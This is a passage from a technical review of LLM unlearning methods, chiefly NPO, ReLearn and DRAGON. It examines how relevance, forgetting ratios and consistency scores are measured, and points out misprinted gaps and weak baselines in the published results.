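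If that is right, TOFU is a favourable case for NPO-RT. Its retain set consists of similarly phrased questions about other invented authors, so training on it reinforces nearly everything in a good answer except the facts. A retain set on unrelated subjects would offer less protection.

The sample responses from Zhang and colleagues fit the conjecture. NPO-RT answered forget-set questions with fluent but incorrect sentences that followed familiar templates, while methods based on gradient ascent tended to produce gibberish. But samples can't replace relevance ratings, and neither can forget quality, because gibberish can pass the test it is based on.

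### Relevance ratings in ReLearn

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did collect ratings in *ReLearn*, and NPO-RT scored very badly. They were testing their own method, also called ReLearn, which trains the model on new, harmless answers instead of directly suppressing the old ones. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, rewrites each forget-set question in four ways (a plain rephrasing, extra context, typing errors and altered logic) and writes a deliberately vague answer to each version. For a question about the fictional Isabella Marquez's email address, for example, the new answer is that people can reach her "through an electronic messaging system using a standard address format".

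Xu and colleagues ran their main experiments with Llama-2-7b-chat on two benchmarks. On TOFU with its 10 percent forget set, they evaluated responses to 200 forget-set and 200 retain-set questions from the training data. On the privacy part of KnowUnDo, which consists of questions GPT-4 wrote about sensitive personal details, they used a separate validation set. GPT-4o rated every response for relevance and fluency from 1 to 5. The scores are averages over three rounds of generating and rating responses.

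The table shows the results on TOFU. The knowledge forgetting ratio, explained below, is the share of forget-set answers counted as forgotten.

| Model | Relevance, forget set | Fluency, forget set | Knowledge forgetting ratio | Relevance, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.32 | 4.88 | 0.03 | 4.71 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 2.12 |
| NPO-RT | 1.04 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 3.47 |
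| NPO-KL | 3.15 | 3.76 | 0.68 | 2.92 |
| ReLearn | 3.55 | 4.76 | 0.81 | 4.72 |

NPO-RT's relevance is almost the lowest possible, and barely better than gradient ascent's. NPO-KL does far better than NPO-RT on the forget set but somewhat worse on the retain set. The order was the same on KnowUnDo, where NPO-RT scored 1.09, NPO-KL 3.49, ReLearn 4.10 and the original model 4.74.

Three volunteers also rated responses from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced them. They gave NPO 1.22 for relevance and 1.18 for fluency, and ReLearn 4.72 and 4.90. "NPO" here means NPO-RT combined with SURE, a technique that updates only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. The ratings therefore confirm that the collapsed variant's answers are poor, but the volunteers didn't rate NPO-KL, whose answers GPT-4o scored as reasonably relevant.

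Sample outputs from the NPO model with SURE explain the low ratings. Asked how fans can reach the fictional Priya Gupta, the model repeated "at" until it hit the length limit. Asked what one of TOFU's authors had contributed to fiction, it produced only line breaks. Its output was also damaged on the retain set, where one answer about a writer's award nominations began fluently with an invented award, then included a stray "at at" and mentioned a literary festival that doesn't appear in the original model's answer.

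### How nonsense counts as forgetting

The knowledge forgetting ratio (KFR) gives this output a nearly perfect score. It counts a response as forgotten if it passes either of two tests:

$$\text{KFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[E_i < 0.3 \ \text{ or the response contradicts the reference answer}\big]$$

Here $E_i$ is the share of the reference answer's key entities (names, places, dates and other central nouns) that also appear in the response. DeepSeek-V3 extracts the entities, leaving out any already in the question, and an encoder matches different forms of the same entity. For the second test, a classifier trained on natural language inference checks whether the response and the reference answer contradict each other. The corresponding knowledge retention ratio is the share of retain-set responses where $E_i$ is above 0.3 and the classifier finds no contradiction.

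This corrects one fault of ROUGE. DRAGON's invented answer about Al-Kuwaiti's parents matches 11 of the 14 reference words, but it would count as forgotten because it contains neither of the true occupations. A row of "at" would count as forgotten for the same reason. Nonsense passes the first test automatically, so a model that produces nothing else gets 1.00. Judged by this ratio alone, NPO-KL, at 0.68, would look worse than NPO-RT.

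Perplexity, a common measure of fluency, can be just as misleading. It is low when each word is easy to predict from the ones before it, so an answer that keeps repeating "at" scores as fluent. The NPO model's answer about Priya Gupta had a perplexity of 1.25, against 7.43 for the original model's correct answer. Xu and colleagues therefore combine perplexity with two measures of vocabulary richness in a single linguistic score.

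The forgetting ratio still helps interpret the relevance ratings, because a true answer is also a relevant one. About a third of NPO-KL's responses don't count as forgotten. If those responses matched the original model's average rating of 4.32, the other two thirds would average only about 2.6. The same calculation gives about 3.4 for ReLearn. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that leaked answers raise NPO-KL's average rating of 3.15.

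### A rubric that suits vague answers

Under the instructions given to GPT-4o, the judge, a good answer addresses the main themes of the question but need not be exact or complete. DeepSeek-V3, which writes ReLearn's training answers, is instructed to make them vague but relevant. ReLearn therefore trains the model to produce almost exactly the kind of answer that GPT-4o is instructed to reward. The rubric does penalize answers that are "vague to the point of being unhelpful", but GPT-4o decides where that point lies.

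The rubric may also score NPO's typical failure, the fluent false answer, too low. Under the rubric, an answer can score high without being accurate. Yet in its worked example, about the ingredients of a Margherita pizza, an answer that lists pepperoni, mushrooms and onions gets a relevance of 1, although it is wrong but on topic. A remark that the pizza is known for its deliciousness gets 2.

Such examples can influence a judge's scores. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, at first included examples in their own judging prompts, and the judge's agreement with human annotators was limited (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The annotators suspected that the judge sometimes scored responses by their similarity to the examples. After Kale and Harris rewrote the rubrics and removed the examples, kappa rose to 0.72 on a fresh sample.

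The rubric's criteria don't explain NPO-RT's low score, since an answer that just repeats "at" would be irrelevant under any sensible rubric. They could, however, account for a good part of the difference between NPO-KL and ReLearn, which is only 0.40 points on TOFU.

People also disagree about whether users should get vague answers. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple to Forget*, count refusals as over-forgetting and want answers that leave out only the sensitive facts and keep all the harmless content. By that standard, a sentence about "established communication channels" keeps too little of the harmless content.

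### Where the probability goes

Xu and colleagues explain the damage by what they call a probability seesaw. At each step, a language model divides a total probability of 1 among all the words it might produce next. Lowering one word's probability must therefore raise others, and the NPO loss doesn't specify which. At first the probability goes to the next most likely word, which may be a sensible word or even another part of the sensitive answer. In one of their examples, the original model's second choice became the NPO model's first. If training continues, these replacement words also become less likely, and the probability spreads over more or less random words.

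They also looked at what each model is about to say at successive layers, the stages of processing between input and output. For the prompt "Carlos Rivera's mailing address is", the original model moves from general words such as "address" and "location" to part of the true answer. The NPO model also reaches "address" before the 20th layer, but after that it produces nothing related and repeats "at". ReLearn's model still produces related words in its later layers, but not the address itself.

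This explanation of the collapse is plausible, but it rests on a few worked examples. It also suggests that gentler training could produce more relevant answers, because a model that stops at the first stage of the seesaw will often give the answer that was originally second most likely. For a question about somebody's birthplace, that is probably another city.

Models fine-tuned with NPO seem to keep the knowledge they were meant to forget, even when they answer with nonsense. When Xu and colleagues switched the unlearned models from one 16-bit number format to another that stores each weight less precisely, NPO's forgetting ratio fell by 18.2 percent. Before the switch, the NPO model completed a sentence about Sven Eriksson's home with a jumble of numbers and "at". Afterward, it gave the correct street address. An irrelevant answer is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost the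 information.

### Questions near the forgotten topic

A model's answers may also become less relevant on questions it was never supposed to forget. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) tested this with Mistral-7B-Instruct in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. The forget set was 50 harmful samples about subjects such as drugs and weapons, and the retain set was 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. They trained the model with NPO-RT until a classifier no longer flagged any of its responses to the forget set as harmful.

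They then built two sets of harmless test questions. For the first, a language model took four keywords from each harmful sample and wrote ordinary questions around them. For example, a bomb recipe that involves mixing two substances might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. They removed invalid questions and any that the forget set could answer, which left 161. They did not use the unlearned model to choose these questions.

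For the second set, Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another model to find questions on which the unlearned model fails. The reward was highest for valid questions that the unlearned model answered with gibberish, and they kept only questions that earned this reward. After they removed near-duplicates and did other filtering, 300 questions remained.

A language model rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10, where a 1 typically means an incomplete or gibberish response.

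| Test questions | Before unlearning | After NPO-RT | Answers scoring 1 after NPO-RT |
|---|---|---|---|
| From keywords in the forget set | 7.26 | 3.66 | 31.7% |
| Found by searching for failures | 6.22 | 1.19 | 82.3% |

The 82.3 percent is a poor estimate of how often an NPO-RT model fails, because the search selected questions because the model failed on them. It does show that hundreds of such questions exist and that the original model could answer most of them. The keyword questions are a fairer sample, and nearly a third of the answers to them were worthless. Standard benchmarks showed little of this damage. The score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, went from 0.535 to 0.536, and the average on MT-Bench, which tests open-ended conversation, fell from 6.70 to 6.04.

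NPO-RT still did better on the keyword questions than the other methods that used the same training data. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty averaged 2.26, and three quarters of its answers scored 1.

The retain set, TruthfulQA, probably explains much of this pattern. It has little to do with the vocabulary of drugs and weapons, so training on it did nothing to preserve the model's answers to harmless questions that use those words. The model's score on TruthfulQA itself rose slightly. Ko and colleagues also tried adding failed questions to the retain set, though with a different method based on gradient ascent. The average score on the keyword questions rose from 3.45 to 6.15 after one round, fell to 2.45 after the second and rose to 4.66 after the third, while new searches kept finding new failures.

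ConceptGuard, the benchmark by Kale and Harris, pairs harmful and harmless uses of the same concept more systematically. It contains 2,583 pairs covering 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity and disinformation. Kale and Harris fine-tuned models on both halves of the pairs, then made them unlearn the harmful half. They tested SimNPO, a variant of NPO without a reference model, so the results are only indirect evidence about NPO. GPT-5.4 rated the helpfulness of answers to harmless questions from 0 to 1, with relevance as one of its criteria.

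| Model | Qwen-2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, before unlearning | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| SimNPO | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Retained model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

SimNPO lost little helpfulness compared with the fine-tuned model but was only about three quarters as helpful as the retained model. Even that figure may be too high, because the models had already been trained on the answers. GPT-5 wrote each test question to elicit a particular response from the training data.

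Kale and Harris rated replies to the harmful questions only for harmfulness, and they instructed the judge to give incomprehensible replies a low score. Nonsense therefore counts as success again, and the ratings don't show whether SimNPO's replies to those questions were relevant.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) examines how a Llama-3.2-3B model answers all 400 questions in TOFU's largest forget set after SimNPO. A search for typical refusal phrases found none. The model's answers degenerated instead, which is consistent with a loss that doesn't train the model on refusals. According to the paper, getting refusals would require training on replies such as "I don't know".

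### Using a forgotten fact from the prompt

A user may also supply the forgotten fact in the prompt, for example by pasting in a document, and ask about it. A relevant answer then has to use what the prompt says. Peng and colleagues tested this on TOFU's 5 percent forget set by putting the true answer before the question. They trained for 20 epochs (passes through the data), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether each response had the right facts. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on 97.5 percent of a sample of 120 responses.

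| Model | Method | Correct without the fact | Correct with the fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | NPO with context term | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | NPO with context term | 0.20 | 0.95 |

After fine-tuning with NPO, the models failed on nearly a fifth of questions whose answer was in the prompt. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the NPO loss, which makes the answer less likely after the question, even when the prompt contains the answer. They add a context term that penalizes divergence from the original model on such prompts. This prevents most of the failures, but the models also recall slightly more of the forgotten facts when the prompt doesn't contain them.

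Harder prompts lowered the score further. Gemma fine-tuned with NPO scored 0.75 when the fact appeared in a longer, noisy paragraph, and 0.58 when the prompt also contained a contradictory claim.

The failures are very different from those in ReLearn. In two examples, the NPO model gave answers that were on topic but false. When asked where the invented author Hina Ameen grew up, with Karachi given in the prompt, it answered Tokyo and explained how Japan's geology had shaped her writing. When asked without any help for the name of an author born in Kuwait City in 1956, it replied, "The author's name is George M. Al-Sabah".

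The averages show the same pattern as these examples. Without the fact in the prompt, the answers of Gemma fine-tuned with NPO had a ROUGE-L overlap of 0.31 with the true ones, although only 19 percent were correct. Gibberish would have an overlap near 0, as the NPO-RT answers did in ReLearn (0.01). The clearest case is PISTOL, a dataset of fictitious contracts, where the overlap after NPO was 0.79 or 0.77, depending on the forget set, and no answer was correct. A model can get such a result only by reproducing the expected sentence with the wrong fact.

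### Retain term, training settings and forget-set size

Models fine-tuned with NPO gave on-topic answers in some experiments and nonsense in others. In ReLearn's results on TOFU, NPO-RT scored 1.04 and NPO-KL scored 3.15. The two models differed in both their retain term and their learning rate, which sets the size of each update, so the retain term alone may not explain the gap. Xu and colleagues tried four learning rates for each method and kept the one with the best balance of forgetting ratio, retention ratio and linguistic score. They did not consider relevance when choosing, and nonsense answers score well on the forgetting ratio.

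| Experiment | Variant | Model and data | Learning rate | Answers to forgotten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | NPO-RT | Llama-2-7B-Chat, TOFU | 0.00001 | Fluent, wrong facts (samples) |
| Peng and colleagues | NPO | Gemma-2B-IT, TOFU | 0.00001 | Fluent, wrong facts (samples) |
| Xu and colleagues | NPO-RT | Llama-2-7b-chat, TOFU | 0.0003 | Relevance 1.04 |
| Xu and colleagues | NPO-KL | Llama-2-7b-chat, TOFU | 0.0001 | Relevance 3.15 |
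| Xu and colleagues | NPO-RT | Llama-2-7b-chat, KnowUnDo | 0.00001 | Relevance 1.09 |
| Xu and colleagues | NPO-KL | Llama-2-7b-chat, KnowUnDo | 0.000005 | Relevance 3.49 |
| Xu and colleagues | NPO-RT | Gemma-2-2b-it, KnowUnDo | 0.0003 | Relevance 1.74 |
| Xu and colleagues | NPO-KL | Gemma-2-2b-it, KnowUnDo | 0.0003 | Relevance 1.74 |

On Llama, NPO-RT had two or three times the learning rate of NPO-KL. On Gemma, where both variants had the same learning rate, their answers were equally relevant. This is only one comparison, on a smaller model, but it weakens the case that a KL penalty keeps answers relevant and retain training doesn't.

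A high learning rate should do harm, because in the formula Zhang and colleagues derive for NPO's drift, the learning rate multiplies the number of steps. A rate 30 times higher therefore has the same effect as 30 times as many steps. For NPO-RT on TOFU, Xu and colleagues used a rate 30 times higher than Zhang and colleagues did and, by a simple count, made about twice as many updates (250 against 125 on the 10 percent forget set). The comparison isn't exact, because Xu and colleagues trained small add-on matrices instead of the full model, and such matrices usually need higher rates.

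The learning rate can't fully explain the relevance scores either. On KnowUnDo, NPO-RT with SURE ran at the lowest rate of all, 0.000005, and still scored only 1.11. Other settings matter too. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* reports that the coherence of SimNPO's output depends on the strength of an added regularizer, a term meant to separate forget-set from retain-set content inside the model. At a low strength, the output was more coherent than with SimNPO alone, but it became less coherent as the strength rose.

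Results can also depend on which team runs the method. On TOFU, the overlap between ReLearn's answers and the true retain-set answers was 0.98 in tests by Xu and colleagues but 0.47 in tests by Cong and colleagues, who used a different set-up. NPO is a baseline in most of the papers that test it, and researchers have less reason to tune a baseline well.

Zhang and colleagues found that the retain term played a larger role when the forget set was larger. To keep the model useful, they gave the retain term five times the weight of the NPO term when forgetting half of TOFU, and twelve times the weight when forgetting 90 percent. But a forget set of 50 samples was still enough to ruin a third of the answers to nearby questions. Peng and colleagues found the same weakness with facts in the prompt whether the model was trained to forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of TOFU, and Kale and Harris saw only a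 small gain from shrinking the forget set.

None of these experiments rated the relevance of answers to forgotten questions at several forget-set sizes, so the direct effect of size is unknown. The effect of the training settings is better established, and changing them can turn NPO-RT's answers from on-topic to nonsensical. An NPO-RT model is therefore a useful comparison for relevance only if someone has read or rated that particular model's answers.

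## In-context methods measured against NPO

Wang and colleagues use NPO-RT as the reference for in-context methods. These methods don't change a model's weights, so they can't damage its language ability as NPO sometimes does. Whether a response fits the question depends on the text the developer adds to the prompt or the sentence that replaces the model's answer.

### Relabelled examples, prompts and filters

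Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023), in *In-Context Unlearning*, introduced the approach with text classification as their main example. Suppose a model has learned from a financial record of someone called Alice, which carries the label "positive". To make the model behave as if it had never seen the record, they build a prompt in three steps:

1. Show Alice's record with a label picked at random, such as "neutral".
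2. Add several other training examples with their correct labels.
3. End with the new query.

The wrong label lowers the model's confidence about Alice, and the correct examples keep this effect from spreading to other queries.

In classification, even a wrong label is a relevant answer, since "neutral" is one of the options, but a wrong answer to an open question can be irrelevant. One of the prompts that Wang and colleagues use for this method (their ICUL baseline) asks for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City and answers with a sentence about Phuong Tran, another invented author, who has mainly written standalone novels. The prompt then gives six correctly answered questions about other authors and repeats the Kuwait City question. A model that imitated the first example would give an irrelevant answer.

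Llama-2-7B-Chat seems to have mostly ignored that example. ICUL's Deviation Score on TOFU's 1 percent forget set is 58.1. Nearly all of that score comes from overlap with the true answers, because Wang and colleagues changed the prompt only for forget-set questions. Random sentences about other authors would hardly reach an overlap of 0.58. Yet the knowledge forgetting ratio is 0.97, so most of the answers probably keep the expected sentence structure but get the fact wrong.

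A simpler method, the prompting baseline, gives the model an instruction that lists the forgotten authors and asks for incorrect answers to anything related to them. When Wang and colleagues added this instruction to every question, the model could hardly answer anything correctly, and its knowledge retention ratio on the 1 percent split fell from 0.85 to 0.04. To avoid this, filter-prompting uses a classifier to recognise forget-set questions and adds the instruction only to those, which gives a retention ratio of 0.84.

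How well a prompt works depends on its wording and on the model. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, found that a one-line instruction to forget didn't change the answers of a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on TOFU. The same kind of instruction worked much better for the Harry Potter books, halving the familiarity with them that Llama-2-7B showed in its answers. Larger models followed the instruction more closely.

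For TOFU, Thaker and colleagues therefore turned to output filters. A second model checks whether each answer contains information about any of the listed authors, and if it does, the system refuses. With GPT-4 as the filter, the system refused between 92 and 98 percent of the forget-set questions, depending on the size of the set, and answered over 99 percent of the retain-set questions correctly. A plain search for the authors' names did about as well. These figures don't measure how the refusals read to a user.

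Wang and colleagues test an idealized version of this guardrail, which identifies forget-set questions without error. It replaces every answer to them with a stock refusal from TOFU's list.

### How DRAGON works

DRAGON uses a filter and writes a new prompt for each forbidden question. After a deletion request, a local copy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes four paraphrases of each question in the forget set, and the system keeps the one closest in meaning to the original. For private records, it stores only the paraphrase's embedding. It never stores the answers, which limits the damage if somebody steals the database.

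When a user asks a question $x$, the detector adds up three signals:

$$f(x) = \text{EM}(x) + \max_{u}\, \cos(e_u, e_x) + \mathbb{1}\big[p_F(x) > \tau_1\big]$$

DRAGON adds three terms and intervenes when the total exceeds a threshold. The first term is 1 if the question contains the name of a forgotten author and 0 if it doesn't. The second is the highest cosine between the question's embedding $e_x$ and any stored embedding $e_u$. The third is 1 if a trained classifier gives the question a high enough probability $p_F$ of being about private data.

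Wang and colleagues tested four detection thresholds, from 0.6 to 0.9, on the 10 percent split. An author's name alone is enough to pass any of them. A question that describes an author without naming them must resemble a stored paraphrase or trigger the classifier to be flagged. The detector flagged every forget-set question at all four thresholds. On the retain set, it wrongly flagged no questions at 0.9, 2.8 percent at 0.7 and 24.7 percent at 0.6. Unflagged questions go to the model unchanged.

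If it does react, DRAGON randomly generates a profile of an invented author, which the model can use to give a false answer. A second language model, the guard model, then writes an instruction with step-by-step reasoning about how to respond. The guard model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on about 1,000 questions with matching instructions. GPT-4o wrote 800 questions about fictitious authors, and the other 200 are paraphrases of TOFU questions.

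The final prompt combines these pieces. In the example that Wang and colleagues print, the question asks for the full name of somebody born in Taipei. The profile describes Jeromy Jordan, a magical realist born in Kyoto in 1982. A request for "either a refusal response or an alternative answer" appears above the profile. The guard model's instruction that the question involves personal information and "must be refused" appears below the question.

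DRAGON's prompt allows the model to invent an answer but also orders it to refuse. Its opening lines tell the model to rely on the supplied information whenever it is uncertain. These mixed instructions probably explain why the same system invented occupations for Al-Kuwaiti's parents but refused to name his genre. Any average over DRAGON's responses therefore mixes invented answers with refusals.

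### The ablation

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see what the part contributes. Wang and colleagues replace the guard model's instruction with fixed text, in three versions:

- Without reasoning instructions, the model gets a single sentence that asks for a response "based on the context", which includes the invented profile.
- The short template asks the model to check for private information, such as an address or family details, and to refuse if it finds any. Names and professions are allowed.
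- The long template breaks the same check into several steps, counts awards among the public facts, and asks the model to cite privacy policies when it refuses.

The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on the three TOFU forget sets. Wang and colleagues don't report Deviation Scores for the stock refusals.

| Method | Consistency score (1%, 5%, 10%) | Deviation Score (1%, 5%, 10%) |
|---|---|---|
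| NPO-RT (reference) | 0.52, 0.52, 0.55 | 46.4, 69.9, 64.7 |
| Stock refusals | 0.08, 0.08, 0.09 | not reported |
| DRAGON without reasoning instructions | 0.81, 0.80, 0.77 | 43.9, 40.9, 39.9 |
| DRAGON, short template | 0.83, 0.82, 0.80 | 41.7, 40.0, 40.3 |
| DRAGON, long template | 0.68, 0.65, 0.64 | 33.5, 30.8, 33.1 |
| Full DRAGON | 0.51, 0.49, 0.53 | 21.4, 23.1, 26.5 |

Full DRAGON has the lowest Deviation Score and the consistency score closest to NPO-RT's. Wang and colleagues conclude that instructions written for each question improve forgetting and keep responses relevant to the context, while stock refusals are detached from the question and may seem unhelpful.

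The gaps they print for the 1 and 5 percent sets are correct. For the 10 percent set, four of the five don't match the scores beside them:

| Method | Consistency score, 10% | Printed gap | Distance from 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusals | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| DRAGON without reasoning instructions | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| DRAGON, short template | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| DRAGON, long template | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
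| Full DRAGON | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The first three printed gaps would be right if the reference were 0.52, as it is for the smaller sets, so somebody probably subtracted from the wrong column. That doesn't explain the 0.14, which would be 0.12 with that reference. The same figures appear in Wang and colleagues' November 2025 preprint and in the version published at ICLR 2026.

The correction doesn't change the order of the methods, but it weakens the contrast between full DRAGON and the versions with fixed instructions. On the largest set, the long template is only 0.09 from the reference and needs no guard model, though its Deviation Score is still clearly worse than full DRAGON's.

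### What a score near 0.8 may mean

By the gap, 0.81 is a worse result than 0.51. That makes sense if the high scores come from parroting. But they could also come from fluent invented answers, which restate much of the question before giving the false fact, so a relevance measure would not be expected to score them lower.

Wang and colleagues print sample responses only from full DRAGON, so readers can't check the other three versions' responses directly, but the instructions are a good clue to how each version responds. In the version without reasoning instructions, the model is told to answer from a context that contains an invented profile. The short template allows names and professions, which many TOFU questions ask about. The long template puts more weight on refusing, and the guard model's instruction, at least in the printed example, is to refuse any question that involves personal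 information. Apart from the small difference between the first two versions, the consistency score falls as the instructions favor refusal more strongly.

The Deviation Scores also make DRAGON without reasoning instructions look very much like a system that invents answers. All four versions leave the answers to retain-set questions almost unchanged, so the Deviation Score divided by 100 is roughly the overlap between the forget-set responses and the true answers. Without reasoning instructions, that overlap is about 0.44, 0.41 and 0.40 on the three sets. Filter-prompting, which asks for wrong answers, has similar Deviation Scores of 43.5, 40.0 and 38.7. The retained model, which also invents answers, gets 41.1, 39.5 and 39.7.

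If every response were either an invented answer or a refusal, and the versions differed only in how often they refused, a plot of consistency score against overlap would put all the versions on a straight line, because both measures would be weighted averages of the same two kinds of response. A line through full DRAGON and the version without reasoning instructions predicts consistency scores of 0.67, 0.62 and 0.65 for the long template, and the measured scores are 0.68, 0.65 and 0.64. The short template fits less well, with scores up to 0.05 above the line.

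We can also use the line to estimate roughly how DRAGON's refusals would score on their own. When DRAGON refused to name Al-Kuwaiti's genre, its reply shared only one word in order with the 14-word reference answer, an overlap of 0.07. The estimated consistency scores at that overlap are 0.32, 0.21 and 0.18 for the three sets. These are higher than the scores for a stock refusal (0.08 or 0.09), but much closer to those than to the scores for an invented answer.

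The wording of that refusal makes the estimate plausible. The model replied that the question "pertains to personal information about an individual", that it had to refuse, and that following policy guidelines was crucial. It did not mention Al-Kuwaiti, his writing or the genre. Apart from the reference to personal information, the reply would fit any question, so it is nearly a template refusal.

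If this is right, hardly any of DRAGON's responses score near 0.5. The average is near 0.5 because it combines invented answers that score near 0.8 with generic refusals that score near 0.2 or 0.3. Changing the ratio of refusals to invented answers would move the average away from the reference. The match with NPO-RT would then depend on that ratio, and would be weak evidence of how well either kind of response fits its question.

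This is an inference from averages, and the straight line doesn't prove it. Responses that reuse the question's words tend to score higher on both measures, so a gradual change in style could produce a similar pattern. The model could also be parroting the question. Repeating the question about Al-Kuwaiti's genre word for word would recover half of the reference answer, though repeating the one about his parents would recover far less. But none of the instructions is to repeat the question, and one is to answer from an invented profile, so invention is the more likely explanation. A few dozen responses from each version, with their individual scores, would settle the matter.

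### NPO-RT as the yardstick

Wang and colleagues justify the reference by saying that models like NPO-RT have shown "strong performance in preserving relevance". They give no relevance ratings to support this and print none of their NPO-RT model's answers. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate another NPO-RT model on the same benchmark, and that model scored 1.04 out of 5 for relevance.

That rating doesn't transfer directly, because the two models had very different training:

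| Setting | Wang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, TOFU | Llama-2-7b-chat, TOFU |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| What training changed | Not specified | Small add-on matrices (LoRA) |
| Forget sets | 1, 5 and 10 percent | 10 percent |

Wang and colleagues used the same learning rate at which Zhang and colleagues got fluent sentences with wrong facts. Wang and colleagues also gave the NPO and retain terms equal weight, which is within the range that Zhang and colleagues tried. So it would be surprising if Wang and colleagues' model only repeated "at".

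On the 1 percent set, the model appears to perform well on most measures. Its knowledge retention ratio is 0.80, against 0.85 for the original model, and its model utility is almost unchanged at 0.633. *GUARD* (2025), which presents another method applied during generation, reports similar results for NPO-RT on Llama-2-7B. The overlap was 0.50 on the forget set and 0.93 on the retain set, giving a Deviation Score of 51, not far from the 46.4 that Wang and colleagues found.

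NPO-RT does much worse on the larger forget sets. Its knowledge retention ratio drops to 0.16 on the 5 percent set and 0.18 on the 10 percent set, and model utility falls to 0.47 and 0.46. The model gets most retain-set answers wrong, although it trained on those answers throughout unlearning. NPO-RT also does badly on the part of the MUSE benchmark that tests forgetting of the Harry Potter books, where it scores 22.8 on knowledge it should have kept, compared with 66.9 for the original model.

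The retention ratio checks facts, so an answer that names the wrong book fails even if it fits the question. A low ratio therefore doesn't prove that the answers are irrelevant, but a model with a ratio this low is an odd standard for helpful responses. Its consistency score also barely changes. The score stays at 0.52 from the 1 to the 5 percent set, while the retention ratio falls by four-fifths, and the score then rises slightly to 0.55. Either the model's forget-set answers stayed almost as relevant as before, or the score is a poor measure of what changed.

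The score on the 1 percent set is also puzzling because NPO-RT's answers seem to contain about as many of the expected words as those of DRAGON without reasoning instructions, yet are much further from the question. If NPO-RT's retain-set overlap was about 0.93, as in *GUARD*, its Deviation Score implies a forget-set overlap of about 0.46. This version of DRAGON has an overlap of 0.44, but its consistency score is 0.81, compared with 0.52 for NPO-RT. One possible explanation is that NPO-RT's answers start with the expected sentence and then ramble. ROUGE recall ignores the extra text, but an embedding of the whole response includes it. If that is what happened, 0.52 is the score of partly damaged answers, and a method should try to score higher.

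NPO-RT would also average 0.52 if it gave on-topic answers scoring 0.8 to 60 percent of the questions and nonsense scoring 0.1 to the rest. Its score would still differ from DRAGON's by only 0.01, even though users would see nonsense from NPO-RT and polite refusals from DRAGON.

Wang and colleagues also call NPO-RT one of the strongest fine-tuning baselines. But in their own results, preference optimization, which trains the model to say "I don't know" to forget-set questions, has a better Deviation Score on all three sets (37.9, 33.0 and 23.7). On the 10 percent set, its retention ratio is 0.64 against NPO-RT's 0.18. Preference optimization would still be a bad reference for relevance because it teaches stock refusals, so a method's overall strength doesn't justify using it to measure relevance.

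The original model would be a more natural choice. Its answers fit the questions and restate them much as DRAGON's invented answers do, so its consistency score may well be near 0.8. If so, the versions that Wang and colleagues mark down for their high scores would be closest to normal conversation. The retained model would also be a good choice, and its invented answers probably score high too.

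### Missing measurements

Wang and colleagues report no consistency score for either of these models, although they had already generated both models' answers to compute the Deviation Scores. The same is true of ICUL, prompting and filter-prompting. The only in-context methods with a consistency score are the guardrail and the versions of DRAGON. Readers therefore can't tell whether DRAGON's answers stay more relevant to the question than those from filter-prompting, which is much easier to set up and doesn't need a guard model.

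The scores have no error bars, and the 1 percent set has only 40 questions. If the individual cosines have a standard deviation of 0.25, about what a mixture of made-up answers and refusals would produce, the average over 40 questions has a standard error of 0.25/√40, or 0.04, which is too large to distinguish a gap of 0.01 from one of 0.05. With the 400 questions of the 10 percent set, the standard error shrinks to about 0.01. The difference of about 0.3 between full DRAGON and the version without reasoning instructions is far too large to be noise, so the guard model's instruction does change the responses, but the scores can't establish that it makes them more relevant.

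Nobody rated the responses for relevance. Even a small test in which people compare a DRAGON refusal with a stock refusal to the same question would be more informative than the gap.

The ablation also covers only one base model and one guard model. Wang and colleagues tried other guard models, but reported only the Deviation Score for them, not the consistency score. With Llama-2-13B as the guard, the Deviation Score on the 1 percent set rose from 21.4 to 33.1, about the same as with the long template. An instruction written for each question isn't necessarily better than a fixed one, and the benefit seems to depend on which model writes it. For hazardous questions, the ablation uses a different measure, Refusal Quality, which scores responses partly on how closely they resemble stock refusals.

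### What stays in the weights

In-context methods don't remove anything from the model, however relevant their responses are. If someone sends the question without the added text, the original model answers it. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore describe their method as a way to patch a model until the developer can update or retrain it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DRAGON protects only models that users reach through a provider's interface, where the provider can run every question through the detector.

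Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2025), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, looked inside models that "forget" on request. They fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models to recognise special markers around a piece of information in the prompt. If the question concerns the marked information, the model should reply "forgot", and otherwise it should answer normally. The training loss has one term for each case:

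$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\text{related}} \log P_\theta(\text{forgot} \mid u, q) \; - \sum_{\text{unrelated}} \log P_\theta(r \mid u, q)$$

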